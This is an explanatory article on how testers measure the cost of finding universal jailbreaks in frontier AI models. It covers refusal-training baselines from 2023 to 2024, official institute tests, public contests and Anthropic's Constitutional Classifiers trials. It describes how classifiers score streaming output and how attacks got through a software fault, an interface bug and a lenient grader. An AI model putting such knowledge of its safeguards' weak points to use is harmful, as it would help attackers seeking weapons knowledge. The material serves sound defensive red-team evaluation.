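# The measured cost of finding universal jailbreaks in frontier AI models

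## What a universal jailbreak is and how its cost is counted

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help that its developer's safeguards are meant to block. Many jailbreaks are narrow, so wording that extracts one forbidden answer from a chatbot may fail on the next question. A universal jailbreak is a reusable strategy that works on nearly every harmful request in a subject area, which gives its user something close to a model without safeguards for that subject. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks that give access to knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. No developer can promise that its safeguards will hold against everyone, so testers ask how much time, skill or money it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

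### The three conditions

Most testers start from a definition by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) say that a universal jailbreak must work reliably, cover the great majority of requests in a domain, and produce detailed, specific answers. All three conditions follow from the attacker they have in mind, a person without scientific training who wants the model to stand in for an expert.

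Reliability matters because a novice cannot check the answers. A trained chemist who receives four sound procedures and one wrong one will probably discard the wrong one, but a novice will act on all five and may lose weeks before noticing a problem, without knowing which step caused it.

Coverage matters because a weapon takes many steps, and failure at any of them can ruin the whole attempt. Sharma and colleagues model a process in which every step must succeed. They give the attacker a 95% chance of completing a step with a fully detailed answer, 50% with a half-detailed one and 5% otherwise. With full answers for all fifty steps, the chance of completing the process is 0.95 to the fiftieth power, about 8%. If the attacker instead gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half detail on the rest, the average chance per step falls only to 77%, but the chance of completing all fifty falls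 to about two in a million. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative, and it probably overstates the protection, since real attackers can ask follow-up questions and recover from mistakes.

Requiring detailed answers distinguishes a working procedure from general textbook knowledge. Testers usually judge detail by comparing the answers with those of a helpful-only model, a version of the same model without refusal training.

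*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which proposes how a developer could argue that its safeguards are good enough, uses a stricter definition. It counts a jailbreak as universal only if a program, or a person with trivial effort, can turn any question into an input that gets the same response as unrestricted access. A technique that needs an expert to adapt it to each new question doesn't qualify, however often it works. Anthropic's wording could include such a technique, so two testers could disagree about whether the same attack is a universal jailbreak.

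### What stands in the way

Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifier safeguards are separate models or probes that scan inputs, outputs or internal activity and block harmful exchanges. Account enforcement acts on the user through identity checks, suspensions, bans and, in the worst cases, a report to the police.

Most tests measure the cost of getting past the model and its classifiers but leave out account enforcement because, as Clymer and colleagues point out, testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks and their results become erratic. They propose that the developer leave the accounts open, tell testers when they would have been banned, and add time to their score for each ban. A different team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, using expert judgement for illegal methods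 that testers cannot try.

### Four units of cost

Testers count the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in hours of expert work, queries to the model, money spent on model access, or bounties paid. There is no fixed rate for converting between these measures.

Hours are the most common measure of effort in human red-teaming, the authorised attempt to break a safeguard, but they are less precise than they appear. For a public trial of its first classifiers, Anthropic had to estimate them from usage logs. The researchers divided the logs into blocks of equal length and counted a participant as working in any block with at least one query. They chose the block length that best matched the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and the researchers warn that self-reports may run high. A beginner's hour also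 counts the same as a specialist's, and the total leaves out any time a specialist spent building tools before the trial.

A developer can count queries exactly, and the measure suits automated search, where a program sends thousands of attempts unattended. The count omits the labour of writing the program. It also weights every query equally, although a query that trips a classifier may bring the attacker closer to a ban, unlike one that goes unnoticed. An attacker who wants to stay hidden is much worse off if all of ten thousand queries are flagged than if only five are, but the count is the same.

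One measure of cost is the money spent on querying the model. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, so testers can multiply the number of tokens used by the list price. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, written for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used this measure to compare models from four companies. Their estimate assumes an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tooling. For anyone else, they write, the figures show the models' relative difficulty but not an absolute price. The estimate also excludes wages, and it changes whenever a developer changes its prices, even if the safeguards stay the same.

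A bounty is a reward that a developer offers for a reported jailbreak. The developer sets the amount, which may be well above or below what the finder spent. Anthropic's trial offered up to $15,000 per report, scaled to the number of questions answered, and paid out $95,000 without receiving a universal jailbreak. Nearly $3,000 of that was for completing the survey. Dividing payouts by reports in such a scheme gives the average price of a partial success. An unclaimed bounty is also hard to interpret, since skilled people may have decided that the reward did not justify the work.

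A count in any of the four units can leave out failed attempts. Suppose twenty people each spend fifteen hours on a system and one of them succeeds at the very end. The group spent 300 hours for one success, which is a better guide to how long the next finder should expect to spend than the winner's fifteen hours. A report that gives only the winner's time makes the safeguard look twenty times weaker. None of the units measures the fear of arrest, which may deter some attackers more than the hours do.

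### Discovery and reuse

The figures in this literature are nearly all discovery costs, the amount someone spends to find the first working universal jailbreak. Using it afterwards is far cheaper. Clymer and colleagues write E(r) for the total time a person spends evading safeguards to get r requests answered. For an attacker who has to fight for each answer separately, E(r) grows roughly in proportion to r. With a universal jailbreak it looks more like

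E(r) ≈ D + u × r

where D is the discovery cost and u is the small cost of applying the strategy once more.

In a hypothetical case, extracting each answer separately takes two hours, while a universal jailbreak takes 100 hours to find and one minute to apply to each request. For 50 requests, both approaches take about 100 hours. For 500 requests, separate extraction takes 1,000 hours, while finding and applying the universal jailbreak takes about 108. Someone who copies that jailbreak from a forum needs about eight hours for the same 500 requests.

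A high discovery cost can give false comfort because an attacker may be able to copy a jailbreak that someone else found. People with no harmful purpose may find jailbreaks and share them, and others may sell them. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to search social media and black markets during deployment, with the budget a novice would have. The developer can make copying harder by patching known jailbreaks. In their hypothetical example, the developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has detected or bought, and if the patch works, the attacker has to incur the discovery cost D again.

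### Crowds and single experts

Anthropic's 4,720 hours came from a programme with an estimated 183 active participants, who averaged about 26 hours each if they did all the work. We can't tell from this total how the same system would fare against one expert who worked on it for six months.

Three hundred hours of work by a crowd are equivalent to 300 hours by one person only if every hour has the same chance of success, regardless of who works it and what came before. Both assumptions are doubtful. An expert learns about the target over time, so the two-hundredth hour may be much more productive than the second. A crowd brings a wider range of ideas, which is why Clymer and colleagues want diverse testers, but its members may also repeat one another's early failures. The researchers' method plots requests answered against time spent separately for each tester, so readers can see whether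 progress came from many people or one.

### Reading a search that found nothing

Several of the best-known tests ended without a universal jailbreak. Such a result cannot show that none exists, but it can set a lower bound on the cost of finding one. Medical researchers have long had the same problem with side effects that do not appear in a trial. Their standard tool is the rule of three, which entered the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. By this rule, if none of n patients suffers the side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its frequency is about 3/n.

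The version for hours works the same way. Let m be the mean number of hours per success, and assume that the chance of success is the same in every hour. The probability of finding nothing in T hours is then e^(−T/m). To get the 95% limit, set this probability to 0.05:

e^(−T/m) = 0.05, so T/m = ln 20 ≈ 3, and m ≈ T/3

If a 300-hour search finds no universal jailbreak, we can say with 95% confidence that the mean time to find one is above about 100 hours. If the true mean were lower, a 300-hour search would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none. The result sets no upper limit on the mean. The lower bound is about 130 hours at 90% confidence and about 65 hours at 99%.

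The limit applies to the mean time, so some attackers will succeed sooner. If the mean is exactly 100 hours, a person who gives up after ten hours has nearly a 10% chance of success. If twenty people each try for ten hours, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%.

The calculation also rests on assumptions that can't be confirmed by arithmetic alone, and the most fragile is that the success rate is constant. Suppose an attacker needs 40 hours to learn how a system behaves, then 20 more on average to break it. A hundred testers with three hours each will log 300 hours and find nothing. The rule of three will then put the mean above 100 hours, although one persistent tester would need about 60. The rate can also rise suddenly when somebody publishes a new technique, or fall because testers get bored.

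The calculation also assumes that future attackers will resemble the testers. To err on the safe side, Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled than the novices the developer fears, have at least the same resources, receive bonuses for success and own no shares in the company whose product they are testing. Feedback from a grader also gives testers an advantage over novice attackers, who have no grader to consult. Anthropic told its participants which of their answers had passed and allowed them a second try. But a lower bound measured with such testers applies only to attackers weaker than they are, not to a well-funded team or somebody with better automated tools.

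A result also applies only to the kind of attack tested. A static attack is fixed in advance, whereas an adaptive attack, which Timm and colleagues call dynamic, changes in response to the target's replies. An AI model can write either kind. If the model rewrites a prompt once without seeing the target's answer, the attack is static, and so is a scripted follow-up message sent whatever the target replied. Static attacks cost little to run in bulk because one prepared set serves for every target. Adaptive attacks cost considerably more because they need a fresh search against each live system, but Timm and colleagues note that they can be particularly effective against the most robust targets, where static attacks tend to make little progress. Their own 2026 comparison used only static attacks. If such a test finds nothing, it gives a lower bound on the cost of static search but doesn't measure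 the cost of adaptive search.

Finally, a successful jailbreak is counted only if it is detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask of any report of zero events how thorough the detection was, how many patients were followed and for how long. Jailbreak tests usually rely on an automated grader, which can miss successes. When FAR.AI staff checked theirs against human labels on 600 responses, it had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses.

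### How the pass mark changes the cost

A tester has to decide what share of the requests a strategy must get a system to answer, and in how much detail, before it counts as universal. This choice can greatly change the number of hours recorded for finding a universal jailbreak. In an invented example, a tester spends 400 hours trying to get a system to answer ten harmful requests. At hour 20 she finds strategy A, which gets six answers with at least half the detail a helpful-only model would give, including two with full detail. At hour 90 she finds strategy B, which gets eight answers with at least half the detail, including five with full detail. At hour 400 she finds strategy C, which gets nine answers with full detail.

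| Pass mark | First strategy to reach it | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Half the requests, half detail | A | 20 hours |
| Three-quarters of the requests, half detail | B | 90 hours |
| Three-quarters of the requests, full detail | C | 400 hours |
| All the requests, full detail | None | Above about 133 hours |

With the same tester and the same safeguards, the measured time can be 20 hours or 400 hours, depending on which mark was chosen before she started. The bottom row has the strictest mark but a smaller number than the row above it, because its 133 hours is a lower bound calculated with the rule of three, while the 400 hours is the time it took to find a jailbreak. Ranking systems without separating lower bounds from observed times would put them in the wrong order.

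A single observed time is weak evidence of the mean time to discovery. If the success rate is constant, one discovery at hour 400 is compatible with a mean anywhere from about 133 to 7,800 hours, at 90% confidence, so the success adds only a very loose upper limit on the mean.

Tests differ in how many questions a jailbreak must answer and how detailed each answer must be. Anthropic's trial set ten questions and looked for a strategy that answered all of them, first at half the helpful-only score and then at a similar level of detail. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI require success on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain, and each answer must contain at least half of the harmful elements on the grader's checklist. A strategy that succeeded on 80% of the questions would meet FAR.AI's required share but not Anthropic's. The choice of questions matters as much when a strategy must answer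 all of them, because the hardest question then determines the cost. In Anthropic's trial, more than thirty reports answered the easiest question at half detail, but only four answered the hardest.

Grading errors also change the effective threshold. If a jailbreak works on 90% of requests but the grader misses 23.6% of real successes, the measured success rate is about 69%, and the jailbreak fails a 75% test that it should have passed.

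In Timm and colleagues' dollar estimates, however, the cost falls somewhat as the share of requests on which a jailbreak must work rises. The estimates include the cost of confirming a jailbreak as well as finding it. The modelled attacker runs each promising candidate on about a hundred requests to be confident that it works across the domain, and a higher threshold takes fewer requests to confirm. The models ranked in the same order by cost at every threshold tried between 60% and 90%.

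## Before classifiers: the cost when refusal training stood alone, 2023–2024

In 2023 and 2024, developers relied mainly on refusal training to stop people misusing their chatbots. Testers usually got past it with little effort. Checking later claims that jailbreaks have become harder to develop requires a baseline from this period, but few testers recorded how long their attacks took to develop.

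### Why discovery was cheap

A model protected only by refusal training both decides whether to help and writes the answer. No separate system checks the text before it reaches the user, so wording that gets the model to comply also gets the attacker the answer. The attacker also sees at once whether an attempt has worked and can adjust the next one.

Once someone had found a working prompt, anyone could copy it for free. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) is a study based on interviews with 28 people who deliberately got language models to produce prohibited output. It reports that write-ups of attacks were scattered around the web, but that the code repositories and Twitter accounts of a few very active users soon became public resources.

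Developers read the same accounts and could train their next model to refuse the prompts in them. While developing the Llama 2 models, Meta measured how well this worked against prompts its own testers had found. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that each new candidate version rejected, on average, 90% of the prompts that had succeeded in earlier rounds. About a tenth still worked, even before anyone had tried rewording the rejected ones.

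### The few times on record

Meta also came closest to measuring effort by the hour. It recruited more than 350 people for red-teaming exercises and counted how many prompts per person per hour drew a violating response. For its 7-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. Training alone had therefore quadrupled the time a tester needed for each successful prompt, from about 33 minutes to about two hours and 13 minutes.

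Meta's figures do not measure the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, because Meta counted each successful prompt separately. Its risk categories ranged from criminal planning to sexually explicit content and unqualified financial advice. It also tested for help with weapons, but described those findings only as marginal and mitigated.

In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the UK government's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) gave a rare official estimate of how long jailbreaks take. Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, it worked with the company Faculty AI to see how hard it was to bypass a language model's safeguards. Users with basic techniques succeeded immediately and got help with a dual-use task, one with both legitimate and harmful applications. More sophisticated jailbreaks "took just a couple of hours", and UK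 AISI judged them to be within reach of relatively low-skilled people. It did not name the model or say how many people took part. It cautioned that its summit demonstrations were meant to inform a broad audience and were not robust evaluations.

In May 2024, UK AISI published a more systematic test, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, which covered the safeguards of four anonymized, publicly available models. When staff asked harmful questions without using an attack, most of the models rarely complied, although one answered up to 28% of a private set. The staff then developed one fairly basic attack for each model. With these attacks, every model complied at least once in five tries on almost every question.

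This was good evidence that the strategies were reusable, because UK AISI developed each attack on a small set of questions and measured it on others. Its staff also asked the attacked models harmless questions on similar subjects and found no substantial loss of accuracy. Reusing a jailbreak in this test therefore took a few queries per request. UK AISI did not report how long its staff had spent developing the four attacks, so the test gives no estimate of the effort needed to find them.

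### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The fullest official figures come from a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published in November 2024 by UK AISI and its American counterpart, US AISI (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both institutes had access to the model for a limited period before its October release.

UK AISI had tuned an attack, based on a publicly known strategy, on the June version of the same model. It ran this attack unchanged on the October version and tried two other public attacks with little or no modification. The requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and from a private set about criminal activity that UK AISI had written in consultation with the Home Office. The percentages show how often the model complied.

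| Attack and requests | June version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Reused attack, HarmBench, one try | 98.7% | 77.8% |
| Reused attack, criminal activity, one try | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| Second public attack, HarmBench, one try | 25.0% | 35.7% |
| Second public attack, HarmBench, five tries | 35.7% | 60.7% |
| Third public attack, separate requests, twenty tries | 53% | 19% |

Four months of further development had not made the model consistently harder to attack. The second public attack worked better on the newer version, but the third worked worse. Even the reused attack's lower scores may not reflect stronger safeguards. UK AISI notes that an attack generally works best on the model it was tuned on.

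With five tries per question, the reused attack succeeded on 97.8% of the HarmBench requests and 85.3% of the criminal ones. If every criminal request had had the same 71.8% chance of success on each try, five tries would have succeeded on 99.8% of them. Instead, about one in seven produced no compliant answer in five tries. UK AISI suggests its attacks suited technical questions better than tasks such as writing. A tester who required an answer to every request would have rejected this attack, even though it worked on most requests on the first try.

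The attack barely reduced the model's abilities. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the October version scored 60.6% without the attack and 60.1% with it. UK AISI also tested the model as an agent that could use software tools, and a simple attack raised its compliance with harmful multi-step tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

US AISI graded the answers' helpfulness from 1 to 5. When its staff asked for harmful help directly, 98% of responses received the lowest score. Under each of four attacks, at least half received a 4 or a 5, and at least 14% received a 5. US AISI took these attacks from the internet, its own red team and UK AISI, and changed them slightly or not at all.

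Because the two institutes borrowed attacks in this way, they spent almost no time finding them. Neither reported how long the originals had taken to develop, and US AISI recommended that future tests account better for the time and information needed to construct a jailbreak.

The next joint test by US AISI and UK AISI, reported in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (December 2024), covered cyber, biological and software capabilities but not safeguards. OpenAI reported its own evaluations of o1's resistance to jailbreaks, and the results of external red teaming, in the *o1 System Card* (2024).

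### The first bounties and contests

Public competitions might have supplied the missing times, since they attracted motivated people and everyone started at a known time. Gray Swan, an AI security company, opened its first competition on 7 September 2024. The contest page, *Ultimate Jailbreaking Arena* (2024), advertised 25 anonymised models from nine providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Gray Swan. A participant broke a model by getting it to comply with three harmful requests from a short list. The first person to break each model earned $1,000, or $2,000 if the model was one of the last five unbroken. The ten people who broke the most models received $1,000 each.

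The organisers expected every model to be jailbroken. In *Announcing the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship*, they planned to continue the contest until a set number of participants had broken each one. The bounties for all 25 models and the ten individual prizes add up to $40,000, the sum that Gray Swan (2024) listed as prizes after the contest. If Gray Swan paid out the full amount, every model was jailbroken.

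According to the same announcement, 631 people made 100,000 attempts and 10,000 submissions, an average of 4,000 attempts per model and ten per submission. Gray Swan did not state how many submissions succeeded or how long each model held. Even a time to first break would have been hard to convert into working hours, because all the models were open to attack at once and hundreds of people moved freely between them. A model could have lasted a day because it was robust or because few participants had tried it.

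A later Gray Swan contest, which ended in about early 2025, gives a rough measure of the effort each break took. *Harmful AI Assistant Leaderboard* lists 1,170 breaks in 16,584 chats for OpenAI's o1, or one in about 14. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it lists 1,933 breaks in 28,181 chats, or one in about 15. Gray Swan ranked the models by total breaks, so GPT-4o came last, even though participants needed slightly more chats to break it than to break o1. Participants broke an entry labelled "gsa-model", apparently Gray Swan's own, only once in about 94 chats.

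These ratios cover both finding an attack and reusing it. The most successful participants each recorded 170 breaks against only five models, so a break must have meant success on a single task. A participant could have used one good strategy for many breaks.

Other contests had different aims. A Singapore government competition on automating attacks and defences drew more than 100 teams, and CSA Singapore (2024) announced the winners in October. The organisers of a 2024 challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON wanted participants to find major flaws in a language model rather than one-off jailbreaks, according to a winner's account in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*.

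Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty*, announced in August 2024, offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as CBRN. It applied to a protective system that Anthropic had not yet deployed, so the reward was not a price for breaking refusal training alone. Anthropic was already running an invitation-only scheme for safety problems in its released models, so Axios's *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) was not quite right in reporting that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs.

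### How much weight the baseline can bear

The official tests and contests all indicate that jailbreaks took little effort to find, and better measurement probably would not have changed this finding. The exact amount of effort is much less certain. The only estimates in hours are Meta's rate for individual prompts and UK AISI's "couple of hours" against an unnamed model. Most other results are success rates, and an attack with a high success rate could have taken ten minutes or three weeks to develop.

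Leaving out preparation time understates the effort the attacks took. But the institutes had limited access, reused old attacks, and expected the public to find more effective methods after release, so a determined attacker in 2024 may have had an easier time than their success rates imply.

Loose definitions of success probably also made jailbreaks look easier to find. Gray Swan required three answers, and UK AISI's question-and-answer tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted compliance without scoring accuracy. Graders could also score answers too highly. US AISI found that a lightly modified version of a published grader often gave perfect scores to jailbreaks that its staff did not consider very helpful. The staff revised the grader until its scores matched their own on 32 of 50 examples and came within one point on 47. UK AISI had based its May 2024 grader on the same published work but also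 used human experts. Some successes from that period might fail a test that required answers as detailed as a helpful-only model's.

These weaknesses matter most when someone combines a figure from 2024 with a later one to calculate how much longer it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Participants in Anthropic's public trial of its first classifiers spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total without finding one, whereas UK AISI's couple of hours is a time to success. Dividing the first figure by the second therefore overstates the measured increase, at more than two thousandfold. If the rule of three applies to the trial, the mean time to discovery is above about 1,570 hours, which reduces the ratio to around 800. Even that ratio compares different models, attackers and pass marks.

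A closer comparison is possible for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. UK AISI's attack had made this model comply with 98.7% of HarmBench requests, and the classifiers guarded the same model in the trial that Sharma and colleagues describe. This supports the view that classifiers made a large difference, but we cannot determine how large because UK AISI did not report how many hours it spent and Anthropic's pass mark was stricter.

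The baseline also provides no price to compare with later estimates, because the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not account for differences in query costs. FAR.AI's 2026 estimates, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts at between $58 and more than $14,000 depending on the model, compare models tested in the same year.

Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. Sharma and colleagues measured an 86% attack success rate against a Claude model without classifiers and tested a version with them on the same attacks. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI reported that its own experts took ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another, with the two models released six months apart. Neither comparison depends on the incomplete records of 2023 and 2024. However, the experts spent the ten minutes finding and applying a vulnerability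 that was already public, so that figure excludes the work of first discovering it.

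## The first classifier trials, to February 2025

In 2024 Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers, a system in which separate models check the guarded model's inputs and outputs. It then invited people to break the system, first in a two-month private trial and later in a public one from 3 to 10 February 2025. Both trials recorded effort in hours and had a fixed pass mark, a combination missing from the tests of 2023 and 2024.

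### How the classifiers work

Anthropic's staff begin by writing a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language. As Sharma and colleagues explain, the rules describe which content the classifiers should block and which they should allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden content includes ways of acquiring, producing and delivering the most dangerous chemicals. The permitted content includes household cleaning products, common medicines and school chemistry. It also includes unrelated wrongdoing, such as making a fake ID, because these classifiers cover only one subject and the model's refusal training handles the rest.

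Listing permitted content helps the classifiers catch attacks. A developer sets a classifier's threshold to keep the number of blocked harmless conversations under a tolerable limit. If the classifier confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry, the developer has to make it more lenient, and more attacks get through. In Anthropic's tests, adding training examples of permitted content improved robustness by more than 40%.

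A helpful-only model writes the training examples, which are requests with harmful and harmless answers for each kind of content on the list. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless queries from contractors, so that the classifiers learn what ordinary use looks like. For the private trial, they also had a language model write new attacks. This method lets Anthropic cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating more examples, without first collecting real attacks by hand.

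The researchers use these examples to turn two language models into classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and decides whether to block it. The output classifier reads only the model's answer, so a coded answer might look harmless to it. For this reason, the input classifier also blocks attempts to set up a code with the model.

Chatbots show their answers as they write them, so a check that waited for the last word would come too late. The output classifier therefore gives a new score after every token. The score is an estimate of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, judging by the part written so far:

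p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ)

Here t₁ to tₖ are the first k tokens of the answer, and y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. In training, every opening part of a harmful answer has the label 1, even when the opening sentence is harmless, so the classifier learns to predict whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes the threshold at any token, the system stops the answer.

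A low score later on cannot reverse a stop, so what matters in use is the highest score so far. Training on the highest score alone can be unstable, because the classifier then learns only from the one token that produced it. The researchers therefore moved gradually from one kind of score to the other:

training score = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

They raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

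The design gives up some accuracy for speed. Classifiers that gave their verdict as a word outperformed those that produced a numerical score, but the researchers used a score for the output classifier because it was simpler to run on text as it appeared. When the classifier stops an answer midway, the user keeps the text that has already appeared. To measure how often this let harmful text through, the researchers took 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts and cut off the flagged ones where the output classifier would have stopped them. A grading model judged 117 of the shortened answers harmful, so the system stopped too late in about 1.2% of attempts.

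### The private bounty

Anthropic announced the private trial on 8 August 2024, and Axios first reported it that day. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* gave researchers until 16 August to apply and said that a universal jailbreak would have to get the model to answer a set number of harmful questions. In the trial, there were ten questions, all on CBRN subjects.

About 800 people applied. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, scored their written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited the applicants with the highest scores. In total, 405 people received invitations, including six recruited in other ways. They included professors, full-time bug hunters and newcomers, and most had tried to jailbreak a language model before. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

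These participants attacked the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by classifiers that Anthropic had built from the same model. They knew how the system was designed. To grade their reports, a language model first listed the main points shared by helpful-only answers to each question. A grader then counted how many of these points a participant's answer contained, and the answer passed if it scored at least half the helpful-only average.

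Anthropic received 113 reports. It set aside 17 as not applicable, another nine because they attacked the wrong subject, and another two because the participants had sent newer versions. None of the remaining 85 reports got answers to all ten questions with half the detail a helpful-only model gives, and only nine got answers to more than six. When the researchers required the same detail as a helpful-only model, no report got answers to more than five. With all of a participant's reports taken together, the best result was six.

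These scores probably make the attacks look more successful than they were. Many participants with high scores had reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or had drawn out very long answers that were bound to contain some of the listed points. When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found many much less useful than answers from a helpful-only model. They concluded that participants had mainly exploited the grading rather than the safeguards, but accepted that the grader may also have missed some useful answers. Participants could collect their money once their answers reached half detail, so they had little reason to develop a stronger attack after that.

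The $95,000 in payouts comes to about $20 for each estimated hour of work. None of it was for a universal jailbreak. One report seemed at first to contain one, but the cause was a fault in the software around the classifiers, which let the participant receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred words, after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it as a universal jailbreak because the classifier had correctly recognised the harmful text.

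Leaving out this success makes sense in a test of the classifiers, but an attacker would not care which part of the system had failed. The trial had one success if it is treated as a test of the whole system as participants found it. But the fault was much easier to repair than a weakness in a classifier would have been, so the success is weak evidence of the cost of attacking the repaired system.

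A more serious limitation is that the system the participants failed to break refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which was too much for a commercial product. Anthropic had set strict thresholds to see whether a robust system was possible at all. A system that refused every request would be impossible to jailbreak but useless, so the effort needed to find a jailbreak means little without the system's refusal rate.

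### What 4,720 hours without success implies

To check their estimate of 4,720 hours, Sharma and colleagues repeatedly used 45 of the 69 surveyed participants to set the length of the time blocks and the other 24 to test it. The ordinary margin of error was much too narrow. To capture the true total in 90% of these checks, they had to widen the interval to cover 99.9% of the simulated estimates, which gave a range of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

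Automated queries could also have distorted the total, because a program can run unattended for hours. The researchers repeated the calculation without queries sent too fast for a person to have typed them, and the mean changed by less than 150 hours. In public, Anthropic usually cited more than 3,000 hours, which matches the bottom of the interval, and news outlets such as VentureBeat repeated that figure.

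The lower bound on the mean time to discovery, roughly 1,600 hours by the rule of three, depends on this estimate of the hours worked. Given the uncertainty in the logs, the bound could be as low as about 1,080 hours, if participants worked 3,242 hours in total, or as high as about 2,480, if they worked 7,417.

The trial had no control group of similar people attempting the same ten questions with the classifiers switched off, so it could not measure how many hours the classifiers added before someone succeeded. Instead, the researchers ran a random 10% of the trial's queries against versions of the model with different safeguards.

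| Version of the model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only | about 16% |
| With refusal training | about 14% |
| With refusal training and an input classifier | 2% |
| With refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that worked on the helpful-only model. Adding the two classifiers cut the success rate by a further factor of about 28. The helpful-only model's low rate looks odd, since it had no training to refuse anything. Sharma and colleagues think participants had changed the meaning of their questions so much to get past the safeguards that even an unrestricted answer often failed the grading. People attacking a model without classifiers would not have needed to disguise their questions so heavily, so the 14% probably understates how easily they would have succeeded.

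### The lighter version and its automated tests

Anthropic then tried to keep the protection while refusing far fewer harmless requests. It based the new classifiers on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. It gave them many more examples of permitted content, used more training data and set new thresholds. These classifiers covered only chemical weapons and guarded the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

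For the test, Sharma and colleagues generated jailbreak prompts for ten questions about chemical weapons. They combined published techniques, techniques from their own testing, and changes to the text such as translation. They discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, so that any blocked prompt might otherwise have worked. The results come from a set of prompts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. Sharma and colleagues put the size of this set at 5,681 in the paper, but refer to 10,000 prompts in their announcement.

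The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Someone picking prompts at random from this set would need on average about 1.2 tries to get a harmful answer from the unguarded model and about 23 tries with the guarded one. No single technique got answers to all ten questions.

The pass mark was lower than in the private trial. An answer needed only a quarter of the points found in helpful-only answers and had to cover at least two distinct harmful topics. This counted some weak answers as successes, so the classifiers might have scored better under the stricter mark. However, the researchers judged complete answers, so the 4.4% leaves out cases in which harmful text appeared before the output classifier stopped the answer.

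All of these attacks were static, whereas the participants in the private trial had two months to adapt theirs. The test shows that the classifiers block most existing techniques and many variations on them, but not how long a person would need to find a new one that works. Twenty-three tries would take an afternoon, and an attacker who learned from each failure might need fewer.

In the test, the classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The researchers estimated from list prices and the average length of real conversations that the classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7%. General-purpose models that Anthropic had simply instructed to act as classifiers caught fewer attacks, refused more harmless traffic and cost more to run.

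The classifiers affected chemists much more than the average refusal rate suggests. In a public collection of chatbot conversations, they blocked an extra 3.4% of those about chemistry. They blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a harder test. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones had trouble following advanced chemistry.

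Anthropic also built a lighter version of the system for the CBRN subjects of the private trial and ran the participants' old queries against it. It blocked more of them than the original system had, and it refused about 1.7% of ordinary traffic, compared with 44% for the original. But the participants had designed those queries to beat the original system, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in the trial had tried to break the new one.

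### The public week

On 3 February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration in which anyone could attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers that screened for chemical weapons content. Participants had to get answers to eight questions, arranged as levels. An automated system immediately graded each answer by comparing it with one from a model without safeguards. On the first day, VentureBeat reported that a bug in the interface had let some people advance through the levels without a jailbreak.

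Anthropic offered no prize at first. On 5 February, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, passed them all on the sixth and seventh days.

Sharma and colleagues then judged which of the four had found a universal jailbreak. They accepted the team's strategy. They considered another strategy borderline because its author had changed it substantially for some questions and had supplied parts of the answer to the last one. The other two participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition. The borderline strategy would have failed under the stricter definition that Clymer and colleagues use, which allows only trivial effort for each new question.

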